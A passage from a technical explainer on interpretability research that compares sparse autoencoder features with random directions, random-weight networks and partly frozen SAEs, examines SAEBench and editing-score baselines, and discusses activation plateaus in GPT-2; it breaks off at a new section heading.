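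Bricken and colleagues didn't include random directions in any of these tests, so their results don't show whether neurons are better than random directions. The ratings couldn't have shown it clearly anyway, since the median random direction could not have scored below 0. Other work has the same problem. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) asked a language model to classify 20 examples for each of 100 neurons in an ordinary transformer. The model was right 56.5% of the time (95% confidence interval 51% to 61%) when chance was 50%, so random directions had very little room to score lower. The output-token test would leave slightly more room and would be easy to extend to random directions.

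### Scores for networks with random weights

The comparisons so far score different directions in the same network. Another control applies the same method to an untrained network. If an SAE finds equally explainable features there, a high explanation score alone can't show that the model learned the feature.

Bricken and colleagues ran this control by shuffling the entries of every weight matrix in their transformer and training a new SAE on its activations. Many of the new features fired on a single token, such as "file" or "nature". The others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code, and Bricken and colleagues couldn't find interpretations that made much sense. They concluded that training gives a network's activations a richer structure than the text alone would.

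Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) reached a less comfortable result in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they compared the trained network with three random versions:

- The weights at the start of training.
- Random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix.
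- The same random weights, but with the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that the model looks up for each token at its input.

In an added control, the trained network received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding. The same token then had a different vector every time it appeared, so no direction could track it consistently.

Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, explained 100 latents from each SAE and performed the fuzzing task. The score was the probability that it would rank a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, with 0.5 expected by chance. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped across the layers, while the noise control stayed near chance. Most other measures of SAE quality followed the same pattern. In the smallest models, the random networks scored noticeably lower than the trained one, which fits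 what Bricken and colleagues found in a one-layer model.

One possible reason the gap closes in larger models is that their SAEs were also larger, since each SAE had 64 latents per dimension. Heap and colleagues suggest that latents in larger SAEs are more specific. This can't be the whole explanation, because SAEs on the 1-billion-parameter model had similar scores with only two latents per dimension. Those small SAEs were much worse at reconstructing the activations, so the score is also a poor guide to how much of a layer an SAE captures.

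Random weights can preserve structure already in the input. Suppose the input vectors are sums of a few feature directions, x = Dz, where *z* lists the feature strengths and is mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives Wx = (WD)z, which is still a sum of a few directions with the same strengths, although the directions have changed. An SAE may therefore be able to recover them. Heap and colleagues also found signs that a small random network with a nonlinearity can make its inputs look sparser than they were. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

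Preserved structure should matter most for text, where single words carry a lot of meaning and most words are rare. In chess, by contrast, an important idea such as a fork need not be rare or correspond to any one symbol. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones.

### Token entropy

If the random networks' features mostly track single words, a measure of how many different tokens activate a latent should separate them from trained ones. Heap and colleagues took the examples that activated each latent most, and added up its activity on each distinct token. If *pₜ* is the share of the total that falls on token *t*, the *token entropy* is

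H = − Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ.

A latent that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

| Network | Fuzzing score in the largest model | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | high | rises with depth |
| Random weights | similar to trained | low, with no similar rise |
| Trained, with noise as input | near chance | high in every layer |

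The trained network's features become less tied to single tokens in later layers, unlike those of the random networks. Entropy alone does not measure quality, since it is also high for the noise control, but it is more informative when combined with explanation scores. In the random networks, latents that fired on many tokens tended to have low scores. In the trained network, some latents fired on many different tokens and still had explanations that predicted their activity well. These are the best candidates for features that go beyond individual words.

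In the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model, for example, one latent fires on "Development" and "Authority" in phrases about economic development. Latents in the untrained version, by contrast, fire on "trainers", whether the word means shoes or simulators, and on "Fest", both in "Comic Fest" and as part of "festivals".

Token entropy uses only the strongest examples, so it would miss other tokens on which a latent fires weakly. It also treats synonyms as different tokens. A latent that responds to a word in only one sense gets the same value as a latent that responds to every use of the word.

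### How much comes from the scoring pipeline

Other interpretability researchers accepted the result in online discussions but attributed part of it to the scoring. Single-token latents are the easiest to explain, because "fires on this word" predicts nearly everything about them. An average over 100 latents gives these latents the same weight as ones that track abstract ideas, so a random network can score well with single-token latents alone. On this view, the tie comes from a fault in the average, and SAE features from trained networks may still be much better. Heap and colleagues agree that SAEs may capture more from trained transformers than from random ones, and say that aggregate scores are not enough to show it.

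The explanations give some support to this reply. One latent in a random network fires on the token "lat", as in "latimes" and "Dovlatov". Llama explained it as responding to common nouns, proper nouns or adjectives "found in various contexts", which misses the pattern. For the latent that fires on "small", the explanation was adjectives describing size, which is too broad but would usually be enough to pick out the marked word. When the wrong answers in a scoring task are easy to rule out, a loose explanation can score as well as a precise one.

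Chen found a different fault in how some pipelines build their examples. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, stores fuzzing tests for GPT-2 small in which 91% of the activating examples have their strongest token exactly in the middle. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked, without using the explanation, was right 97.9% of the time, averaged over activating and non-activating examples. The language models were right 83.8% of the time. Chen had to reconstruct which tokens the tests had marked, but the same rule still reached 88.0% when Chen instead placed the marks in non-activating examples at random.

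This shortcut would work for any direction, because the strongest token of a random direction can also sit in the middle of its example. If language models used it, all scores would rise and the gap between learned features and random directions would narrow. But Chen found little sign that they do, since the models rarely followed the shortcut in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer (16 for each language model). The shortcut is also unlikely to explain the tie between trained and random networks, because the noise control went through the same scoring procedure and stayed near chance.

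In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out that the score depends on how interpretable the latent is, but also on the skill of the model that writes the explanation and the model that uses it. A low score may therefore mean that the explainer missed the pattern, as it did with "lat". In Cunningham and colleagues' later layers, a weak explainer could hide a real difference between learned features and random directions. Paulo and Belrose propose measures that don't use a written explanation.

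High scores can also be misleading. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested some of the best-scoring explanations from Bills and colleagues. These explanations reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of only about 0.6 out of 1.

Measures that don't depend on explanations can separate some cases that have similar explanation scores. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found high detection scores for SAEs trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2, but those features did not recur when the SAE was retrained from a different starting point. In vision models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tested several measures on trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations. The measures it proposes dropped sharply for both controls, while CKNNA, an existing measure that compares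 nearest neighbours in two representations, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

Explanation scores can also be similar for SAEs trained differently on the same network. Korznikov and colleagues report scores of 0.90 for fully trained SAEs and 0.87 for SAEs with some of their parts frozen at random values.

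## Sparse autoencoders whose parts are frozen at random values

Korznikov and colleagues obtained the scores of 0.90 and 0.87 by giving fully trained and partly frozen SAEs the same tests. They also trained ordinary SAEs on artificial data, where they could check directly whether the SAEs had found the right features.

### Recovering known features

For the artificial data, Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 feature directions uniformly at random in a space of 100 dimensions. They then built each activation vector as

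x = Σ bᵢ cᵢ fᵢ.

Here fᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, bᵢ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is its strength. Each vector contained 20 features on average. In a "constant" setting, all features were equally common. In a more realistic heavy-tailed setting, the most common feature appeared in about one vector in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000.

They trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on these vectors. Each had a target L0 of 20 and 3,200 latents, so a perfect SAE would have one latent for each feature. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested sets of latents so that the smaller sets can reconstruct the activations on their own. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine with the nearest decoder direction was above 0.8. The nearest of 3,200 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.33.

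In the heavy-tailed setting, all four SAEs had an explained variance of about 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%.

The low figures are partly due to many of the features being rare, since the SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common ones. If these were exactly the top 7% to 9%, they would account for between 50% and 59% of all feature appearances, which makes an explained variance of 0.71 less surprising. But the most common 43% would account for almost 99% of appearances, and TopK's explained variance was no higher than that of the other SAEs. Explained variance therefore could not be used to detect that one SAE had found about five times as many features as another.

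Rarity can't explain the results in the constant setting. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, while the other three recovered almost none, with an explained variance of about 0.67. BatchTopK, for example, found three of the 3,200 features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK does better because it limits the number of active latents on every input, which leaves less room for other ways of reconstructing the data.

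The features in this experiment occur independently, unlike those of a real network, so Korznikov and colleagues repeated the experiment on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated and hierarchical features. These are their results at an L0 setting of 20.

| Architecture | Explained variance | Average cosine between true and learned features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
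| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

They take this as confirmation because three of the four again combine good reconstruction with poor recovery. But both columns rank the architectures in the same order, so explained variance did help identify the better SAEs here.

Recovery also seems to depend on how the SAE is trained. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs, including BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, on the same benchmark with its recommended settings. For nearly all of them, the average cosine similarity between latents and true features was between 0.56 and 0.79. These averages are not directly comparable with the figures in the table because Chanin matched each latent to a different feature before averaging.

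### Three partly frozen SAEs

Nobody knows the true features of a language model. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream at layers 12 and 19 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B and at layer 16 of 32 in Llama-3-8B. Each SAE had 32 latents per residual-stream dimension, or 73,728 for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. They also trained three restricted versions with the same data and settings.

- **Frozen Decoder.** Each latent writes a fixed random direction. The encoder trains as usual, so the SAE still learns when each latent should fire.
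- **Frozen Encoder.** Each latent has a fixed random encoder row. Training sets only the threshold at which it fires and the direction it writes.
- **Soft-Frozen Decoder.** The decoder directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point. If a training step takes one farther away, the procedure moves it back to the limit. The encoder trains freely.

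They gave every version four tests. Two of these were explained variance and an auto-interpretability score. For the latter, GPT-4o-mini explained 200 latents from their top examples, then judged which of 100 other sequences would activate each latent. Half of those sequences did activate it, so guessing would score 0.5.

The other two tests come from *SAEBench*, a benchmark suite by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025). *Sparse probing* looks for latents that track a labelled concept, such as the language of a text. It picks the latent whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept, then trains a classifier on that latent alone. Another version uses the top five latents. *Editing* tests whether changing latents can alter one fact the model gives about a city or person without altering its other facts about them.

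The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma, with an L0 of 160. Each value is an average over three random seeds.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder, covariance-matched | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
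| Frozen Decoder, isotropic | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.562 |
| Frozen Encoder, isotropic | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| Frozen Encoder, covariance-matched | 0.112 | 0.609 | 0.682 | 0.400 |

Covariance matching helps the frozen decoder reconstruct activations but badly hurts the frozen encoder. One likely reason is that covariance-matched directions cluster around the few axes along which this model's activations vary most. This clustering helps the decoder, but it makes many encoder rows nearly identical, so many latents fire on the same inputs.

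### Why random decoder directions reconstruct so much

An explained variance of 0.43 seems high for untrained directions. If activation vectors were isotropic in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, any 160 directions chosen in advance would capture on average 160/2304, or about 7%, of a vector's squared length.

The SAE can choose a different 160 for every input. Across all 73,728 random directions, the squared cosine with a given vector averages 1/2304. For the 160 directions that point most nearly the same way as the vector, it averages about 10/2304. These 160 values add up to

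S ≈ 160 × 10 / 2304 ≈ 0.69.

The best weighted sum of the chosen directions captures about S/(1 + S), or 0.41, of the vector's squared length, close to the 0.43 that Korznikov and colleagues measured. The match is partly luck, because real activations aren't isotropic and an SAE's encoder doesn't always find the best directions. But it shows that directions chosen well from a large random set can capture much of a vector's squared length. Korznikov and colleagues suggest the same explanation but don't claim to have confirmed it.

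*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used the frozen decoder on AlphaEarth, a set of vectors that describe places on the Earth's surface. With 16 of its 1,024 random directions active for each place, the frozen decoder explained 0.78 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for the first 16 principal components. Fully trained SAEs reconstructed the data better than every baseline at every L0 tested.

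### Which baseline comes close on which test

Korznikov and colleagues summarise their results by comparing the fully trained SAE with the best baseline on each test.

| Test | Fully trained | Best baseline | Which baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | Soft-Frozen Decoder |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 | Soft-Frozen Decoder |
| Probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 | Frozen Decoder |
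| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | Soft-Frozen Decoder |

(Their summary gives 0.87 for auto-interpretability, but their results section gives 0.88 for the soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE.)

No single baseline comes close to the trained SAE on every metric. The Soft-Frozen Decoder trails it by 0.06 on one-latent probing and 0.13 on five-latent probing. The covariance-matched Frozen Decoder, which does best on probing, trails it by 0.17 on editing and 0.28 on explained variance.

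They also tested the differences for statistical significance. Five frozen versions, two architectures (BatchTopK and JumpReLU) and three layers make 30 comparisons for each test.

| Test | Comparisons in which the trained SAE scored significantly higher |
|---|---|
| Explained variance | 30 of 30 |
| Probing, one latent | 21 of 30 |
| Editing | 20 of 30 |

With only three seeds per version, a real difference could easily miss significance. Many of the comparisons that miss significance also involve the Soft-Frozen Decoder, including all six of its comparisons on editing. Without it, the trained SAE is significantly better in 19 of 24 comparisons on probing and 20 of 24 on editing.

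The Frozen Decoder's probing and auto-interpretability scores provide little evidence about random directions. Both scores depend only on when latents fire and how strongly, which depends on the encoder, and the Frozen Decoder's encoder is trained. Chanin showed this by shuffling the decoder directions of a trained SAE so that each latent had another latent's direction. The five-latent probing score went from 0.858 to 0.857, and the auto-interpretability score stayed at 0.790.

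Of the three, the Frozen Encoder is closest to the random directions discussed in earlier sections, because each of its latents fires when an activation's value on a fixed random direction passes a threshold. Only about 30% of these latents had auto-interpretability scores above 0.7, while the fully trained SAE had an average score of 0.90. Cunningham and colleagues also found that random directions are hard to explain.

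The Frozen Encoder did better on probing, scoring 0.638 with one latent. But the probe uses the best of 73,728 latents for each concept, and Korznikov and colleagues note that a dictionary this large can inflate the score by itself. The trained SAE's latents are selected the same way, and it still scores higher than the Frozen Encoder, by 0.08 with one latent and 0.12 with five.

### Why a soft-frozen direction is not random

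The claim that random baselines match trained SAEs therefore depends mostly on the Soft-Frozen Decoder. Its minimum cosine of 0.8 still leaves a great deal of room to learn in a high-dimensional space.

Let *u* be a latent's random starting direction and *f* the direction of a feature perpendicular to it. The direction

v = 0.8u + 0.6f

has length 1, because 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Its cosine with *u* is 0.8, so it satisfies the limit, and its cosine with *f* is 0.6. Each latent can therefore move from almost no overlap with a feature to thirty times the chance level of about 0.02. The feature may not be exactly perpendicular to *u*, but in so many dimensions it nearly always will be close.

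Several soft-frozen latents together can represent a feature better than one. If ten of them each have a cosine of 0.6 with *f* and fire equally, their components along *f* add up to 6. Their random components are nearly perpendicular to one another, so they add up to a vector of length about 0.8 × √10, or 2.5. The cosine between the sum of the ten latents and *f* is then about 0.92.

Korznikov and colleagues offer a probability bound that seems to point the other way. They calculate the chance that an arbitrary feature lies within a cosine of 0.8 of at least one of the 73,728 starting directions:

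P ≤ 73,728 × exp(−2304 × 0.8² / 2) < 10⁻³¹⁵.

This shows that a soft-frozen latent will practically never be able to point exactly along a given feature. Even if it started from the nearest of the 73,728 random directions, it could reach a cosine of at most about 0.67. A soft-frozen SAE would therefore recover almost no features by the 0.8 standard used on the artificial data. But the bound doesn't support Korznikov and colleagues' further conclusion that soft-frozen directions are unlikely to align with meaningful features beyond their chance alignment at the start. A latent can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature without pointing exactly along it.

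They also tried stricter limits of 0.90 and 0.95. The table also includes the isotropic Frozen Decoder, which in effect has a limit of 1, and lists the largest cosine each limit allows with a perpendicular feature.

| Minimum cosine with starting direction | Largest cosine with a perpendicular feature | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Frozen Decoder) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
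| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit (fully trained) | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

The editing scores in the first two rows suggest that editing is sensitive to what the decoder has learned. The score is 0.562 with the decoder frozen and 0.681 when each direction can turn by up to 18 degrees. This small learned change evidently produces much of the gain from training the decoder, since it closes three quarters of the gap to the fully trained SAE in editing score and about 60% of the gap in explained variance. Probing scores don't follow this pattern, but probing doesn't use the decoder directions. Korznikov and colleagues emphasise how little the probing and editing scores change between 0.80 and 0.95, and conclude that both tests are insensitive to what the decoder has learned.

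The idea for this baseline came from watching an SAE train. After 5% of the training steps, a JumpReLU SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end of training, and most of its decoder directions had barely moved. Korznikov and colleagues call this *lazy training*, and suspect that much of what looks like feature discovery is slight adjustment of random directions.

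Other experiments suggest that the directions keep changing long after reconstruction has levelled off. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs from different random starting points on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction error levelled off by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but the similarity between the decoders of different SAEs kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and ended at 2.44 times the level expected of random dictionaries. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, with limited training, decoder similarity can stay within 1.5% of a random baseline even when reconstruction looks finished. An SAE whose decoder is still nearly random after 5% of training may therefore be only partly trained.

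### What would an edit that does nothing score?

The Soft-Frozen Decoder's best result is on editing, where it slightly outscored the trained SAE. The editing test, from Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), *RAVEL*, starts with facts the model gets right, such as that Paris is in France and that people there speak French. To change only the country, the experimenter runs the model on a text about Tokyo, copies the values of selected latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and lets the model continue the text about Paris. The edit succeeds fully if the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

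The *cause* score is the share of cases in which the target fact changes as intended. The *isolation* score is the share in which other facts stay the same. The overall score is their average:

score = ½ (cause + isolation).

An edit that does nothing has a cause score of 0, because it never changes the target fact, and an isolation score of 1, because it never disturbs another fact, so its overall score is 0.5. Copying the whole activation from Tokyo to Paris could also score about 0.5, by changing every fact about Paris to the corresponding fact about Tokyo. Editing scores only a little above 0.5 are therefore very weak evidence that an SAE has separated the facts.

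SAEBench adds a complication. It replaces the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction and leaves out the reconstruction error, meaning the part of the activation that the SAE failed to capture. Copying no latents at all can therefore still damage the model's answers and lower the isolation score. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, describes an edit that keeps the error. If *h* is the original activation, *D* the decoder matrix, and *z* and *z′* the latent values before and after the edit, the new activation is

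h′ = h + D(z′ − z).

If *z′* equals *z*, the edit changes nothing and scores 0.5. Karvonen and colleagues left the error out because including it often lowered editing scores by about 0.02.

A baseline of 0.5 changes how to read the results outside layer 12.

| Model and layer | Fully trained, BatchTopK and JumpReLU | All frozen versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 0.720 and 0.722 | 0.400 to 0.739 |
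| Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | 0.512 and 0.511 | 0.491 to 0.509 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 16 | 0.533 and 0.527 | 0.482 to 0.521 |

At Gemma's layer 19 and in Llama, the frozen versions score close to the trained SAEs on editing because none of them does much better than an edit with no effect. In Llama, for example, the JumpReLU SAE with a covariance-matched frozen decoder seems to have failed to train, since its explained variance was 0.000 and its probing accuracy was 0.500. It still scored 0.485 on editing, only 0.04 less than the fully trained version.

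One possible explanation is that by the later layers, the model has already moved the relevant information to other tokens. SAEBench changes the activation only at the last token of the name, so the change would no longer affect the answer. Karvonen and colleagues had the same problem with a different test, in which removing latents stopped having any effect in later layers.

The Llama scores are harder to interpret because, as Chanin notes, SAEBench's editing data is specific to Gemma-2-2B. The null score is 0.5 only if the model gets the original facts right. If the prompts include facts that Llama gets wrong, an edit that does nothing would score below 0.5.

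Layer 12 is therefore the only one of the three layers where we can learn much about the SAEs from the editing scores. There, the trained SAE scored significantly higher than the frozen versions in eight of ten comparisons, and both exceptions were Soft-Frozen Decoders. The BatchTopK SAE with a fully frozen decoder scored between 0.55 and 0.56, and its improvement over an edit that does nothing was about a quarter of the trained SAE's. The isotropic Frozen Encoder's improvement was almost two thirds of the trained SAE's. A rough upper limit is the score of 0.87 that Karvonen and colleagues report for a method that learns the directions to edit from labelled examples.

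The Frozen Encoder's score of 0.641 is still surprisingly good for latents that fire on random patterns. However, the directions these latents write are trained, and SAEBench also uses 7,000 labelled examples to train the selection of latents to copy. With tens of thousands of latents available, this selection can find useful combinations even if few latents are meaningful individually.

### Which gaps are larger than the noise?

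An SAE's score varies with the test's random seed. Chanin measured this by running each SAEBench test five times on a public SAE with about 65,000 latents, trained on the same Gemma layer. If the standard deviation across runs is *s*, two single-run scores must differ by about 3.93*s* before the difference is reliable at the 95% level. The table compares this threshold with the gaps at layer 12.

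| Test | Trained SAE minus best baseline | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, one latent | 0.029 | 0.035 |
| Probing, five latents | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.03 | 0.016 |
| Editing | −0.008 | 0.004 |

If the thresholds are taken at face value, the trained SAE is reliably better on two tests, reliably worse on one and tied on one. But the two studies had different set-ups, which matters for three of the four rows.

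The editing threshold accounts only for the noise from repeating the test on one SAE. Korznikov and colleagues trained each version three times, and the fully trained SAE's editing score had a standard deviation of 0.049 across seeds, about 50 times what Chanin found for repeated tests. The Soft-Frozen Decoder's lead of 0.008 is too small to distinguish from that variation.

One-latent probing has a similar problem, because its gap of 0.029 could be due to chance by Korznikov and colleagues' own significance test. Averaging over three runs should lower Chanin's threshold to about 0.02, which is below the gap, but scores vary more between trained SAEs than between repeated tests.

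Chanin's auto-interpretability threshold of 0.016 comes from scoring 1,000 latents, whereas Korznikov and colleagues scored 200 in a single run. When Chanin scored 200 latents in another experiment, the standard deviation rose from 0.004 to 0.010. That would raise the threshold to about 0.04, so a gap of 0.03 would not be reliable.

The clearest difference is on five-latent probing, where the gap is about three times its standard error even after allowing for variation between training runs. When a gap is within the noise, the two SAEs may still differ in quality, but these tests can't distinguish them with this many runs.

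Chanin found that several tests rank even fully trained SAEs unreliably. When four variants of a Matryoshka SAE were each trained with three seeds, a different variant scored highest on one-latent probing for each seed. The most reliable probing test in the study used 113 datasets instead of SAEBench's original five.

Two other SAEBench tests had a more basic fault, which was that their scores could fall as an SAE trained for longer. *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) takes a classifier that confuses two concepts, such as profession and gender, and checks whether zeroing a few latents removes the unwanted one. *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) checks whether zeroing the latents for one class harms the classifier for that class more than the classifiers for others. Both scores fell with longer training when Chanin zeroed 500 latents, and SCR fell in two of four SAEs even at its standard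 setting of ten. On synthetic data, a perfect SAE, built from the true features, also scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

### SAEs with entirely random weights

All three frozen baselines have some trained parts. Chanin tested an SAE with entirely random weights, setting a single threshold for all its latents so that its L0 matched a trained SAE's. The table compares this random SAE with the trained SAE and with the version whose decoder directions Chanin shuffled.

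| Test | Trained SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Probing, larger set of datasets | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The trained SAE scored higher than the random one on all six tests, so SAEs can do better than random. Without a measured baseline, the random SAE's probing scores of about 0.74 could still be mistaken for a weak success. Its auto-interpretability score of 0.694 is even less impressive than it looks, because SAEBench tests each explanation on 14 examples, ten of them random. If none of those ten activates the latent, answering "no" every time would be right 71% of the time.

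The random and shuffled SAEs scored well below 0.5 on editing because their faulty reconstructions damage the model's answers. A trained SAE must therefore both reconstruct activations reasonably well and separate one fact from another to score well on this test.

SCR and TPP, the tests Chanin advises against, both drop to almost zero for the random SAE. A test can evidently distinguish a trained SAE from a random one and still rank trained SAEs poorly. Making this distinction is therefore only a minimum requirement for a test, just as beating a random baseline is for an SAE.

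In a separate experiment on the vision model CLIP, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with randomly initialised ones by looking at the images that activate their latents. Some trained latents in layers 3 and 9 had clearer themes than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. This comparison has the same weaknesses as the similar visual comparison that Szegedy and colleagues made in 2013.

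*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* used SAE latents to find matching items in formal mathematics, code and biomedical vocabularies. As a control, it replaced the SAE's encoder with a random one of the same width. The trained SAE did significantly better in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied in the other. On formal mathematics, its lead was between 0.10 and 0.55 in mean reciprocal rank, a score that is 1 when the right match always comes first. The random encoder's uneven activity may explain part of the lead.

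### How the conclusion changed

Korznikov and colleagues concluded in the abstract of their first version that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In a summary posted with it, they called SAEs "barely better than random baselines". They conclude instead in the later abstract that current tests are not enough to certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They also report there that three of the four architectures failed to recover the artificial features, whereas in the first abstract they had described a failure of SAEs in general. They now call their findings a critique of evaluation methods in the paper's main text, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

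The results support the narrower conclusion much better than the original one. An auto-interpretability score of 0.90 is weak evidence that an SAE's decoder directions are right when an SAE whose directions must stay near random ones scores 0.87 or 0.88. Heap and colleagues similarly found that SAEs had similar scores on trained and random networks. But the trained directions could still be better than random ones, since the test doesn't measure the directions themselves.

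Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new kind of SAE also train all three frozen versions, test them in the same way with several seeds, and report the gap on each test separately rather than a single pass or fail. Adding an SAE with entirely random weights and an edit that does nothing would show how much of each score requires no learning.

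## How strongly a model responds to a push along random and learned directions

A *sensitivity test* checks the directions that an SAE's latents add to the model's activations, which auto-interpretability and probing scores don't test. The researcher pushes the activation vector for some input a set distance along a direction, runs the rest of the model, and measures how much the result changes. If a learned direction is part of the model's computation, a push along it should change the result more than an equal push along a random direction.

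### Pushing an activation and measuring the change

The simplest push adds a multiple of the direction *d* to the activation *x*. To keep the activation's length fixed, some researchers instead rotate *x* towards *d* by an angle θ:

x(θ) = cos θ · x + sin θ · ‖x‖ · d⊥ / ‖d⊥‖.

Here d⊥ is the part of *d* perpendicular to *x*. At 0° the activation is unchanged, and at 90° none of the original remains.

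Researchers measure the change either in the model's output or at a late layer. For the output, the usual measure is the *KL divergence* between the next-token probabilities before the push, *P*, and after it, *Q*:

KL(P‖Q) = Σₜ P(t) ln( P(t) / Q(t) ).

Suppose the model chooses between only two tokens.

| | Token A | Token B | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
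| After a small push | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.011 |
| After a larger push | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.226 |

The last figure is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or 0.365 − 0.139. The larger push moves the probabilities six times as far as the small one but produces about 21 times the KL divergence, because for small changes KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change. A graph of KL divergence against the size of the push therefore starts nearly flat in any smooth model, so a flat start is weak evidence of anything special.

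The alternative is to measure the straight-line distance between the late-layer activations with and without the push. For small pushes in a smooth model, this distance grows in proportion to the size of the push, so an unusually flat start is easier to recognise. However, the distance also includes changes that don't affect the output.

### Activation plateaus and error correction

Heimersheim and Mendel ran GPT-2 small on ten-token texts and pushed the last token's activation early in the model. When they rotated real activations in random directions, the KL divergence barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. They call this flat stretch an *activation plateau*. They then repeated the test from artificial starting points, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. From those points, the KL divergence began to rise immediately. The plateau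 can't come only from the shape of the KL formula, because the formula was the same in both cases.

One hypothesis is that plateaus are a form of error correction. A network that computes in superposition needs to ignore the small false readings that interference produces. A push in a random direction changes many features slightly, and the network should suppress most of these changes. A push of the same length along a true feature direction puts all its effect into one feature. The hypothesis therefore predicts longer plateaus along random directions than along feature directions.

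As a rough calculation, suppose GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream represents 20,000 features, and changes in a feature smaller than a threshold *T* have no effect on the network. A push of length *c* along a feature changes that feature by *c*, so it reaches the threshold when *c* = *T*. A random push of the same length changes a typical feature by only about *c*/√768, or 0.04*c*, and the most strongly affected feature by about 0.15*c*. The random push must therefore be nearly seven times as long before any feature reaches the threshold.

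Plateaus seem to result from training. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved step by step from the activation for one text to the activation for another. In randomly initialised models, the output changed at a nearly constant rate. In trained models, it often stayed almost the same, jumped, and then stayed almost the same again. The jump was sharper in larger models and after more training. In Qwen2-0.5B, it appeared between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text ending in "in" instead of "very", which call for different next words. It did not appear between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". Janiak and colleagues conclude that activations fall into large stable regions that correspond to differences in meaning.

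Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, traced the effect largely to the MLP blocks of GPT-2 Large. Holding the outputs of all the MLP blocks at their average values along the path removed the plateaus, while doing the same to the attention blocks made little difference. The plateaus became flatter and their edges sharper with each additional layer between the push and the measurement. They also appeared in a version of the model without layer normalisation.

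These findings fit error correction, since an MLP's nonlinearity is a natural place for a network to suppress small readings. They don't confirm it, because a stable region could also form without any mechanism that treats individual features specially. Evidence for such a mechanism would have to show that the model's response depends on the direction of the push.

### Reconstruction errors that looked worse than random

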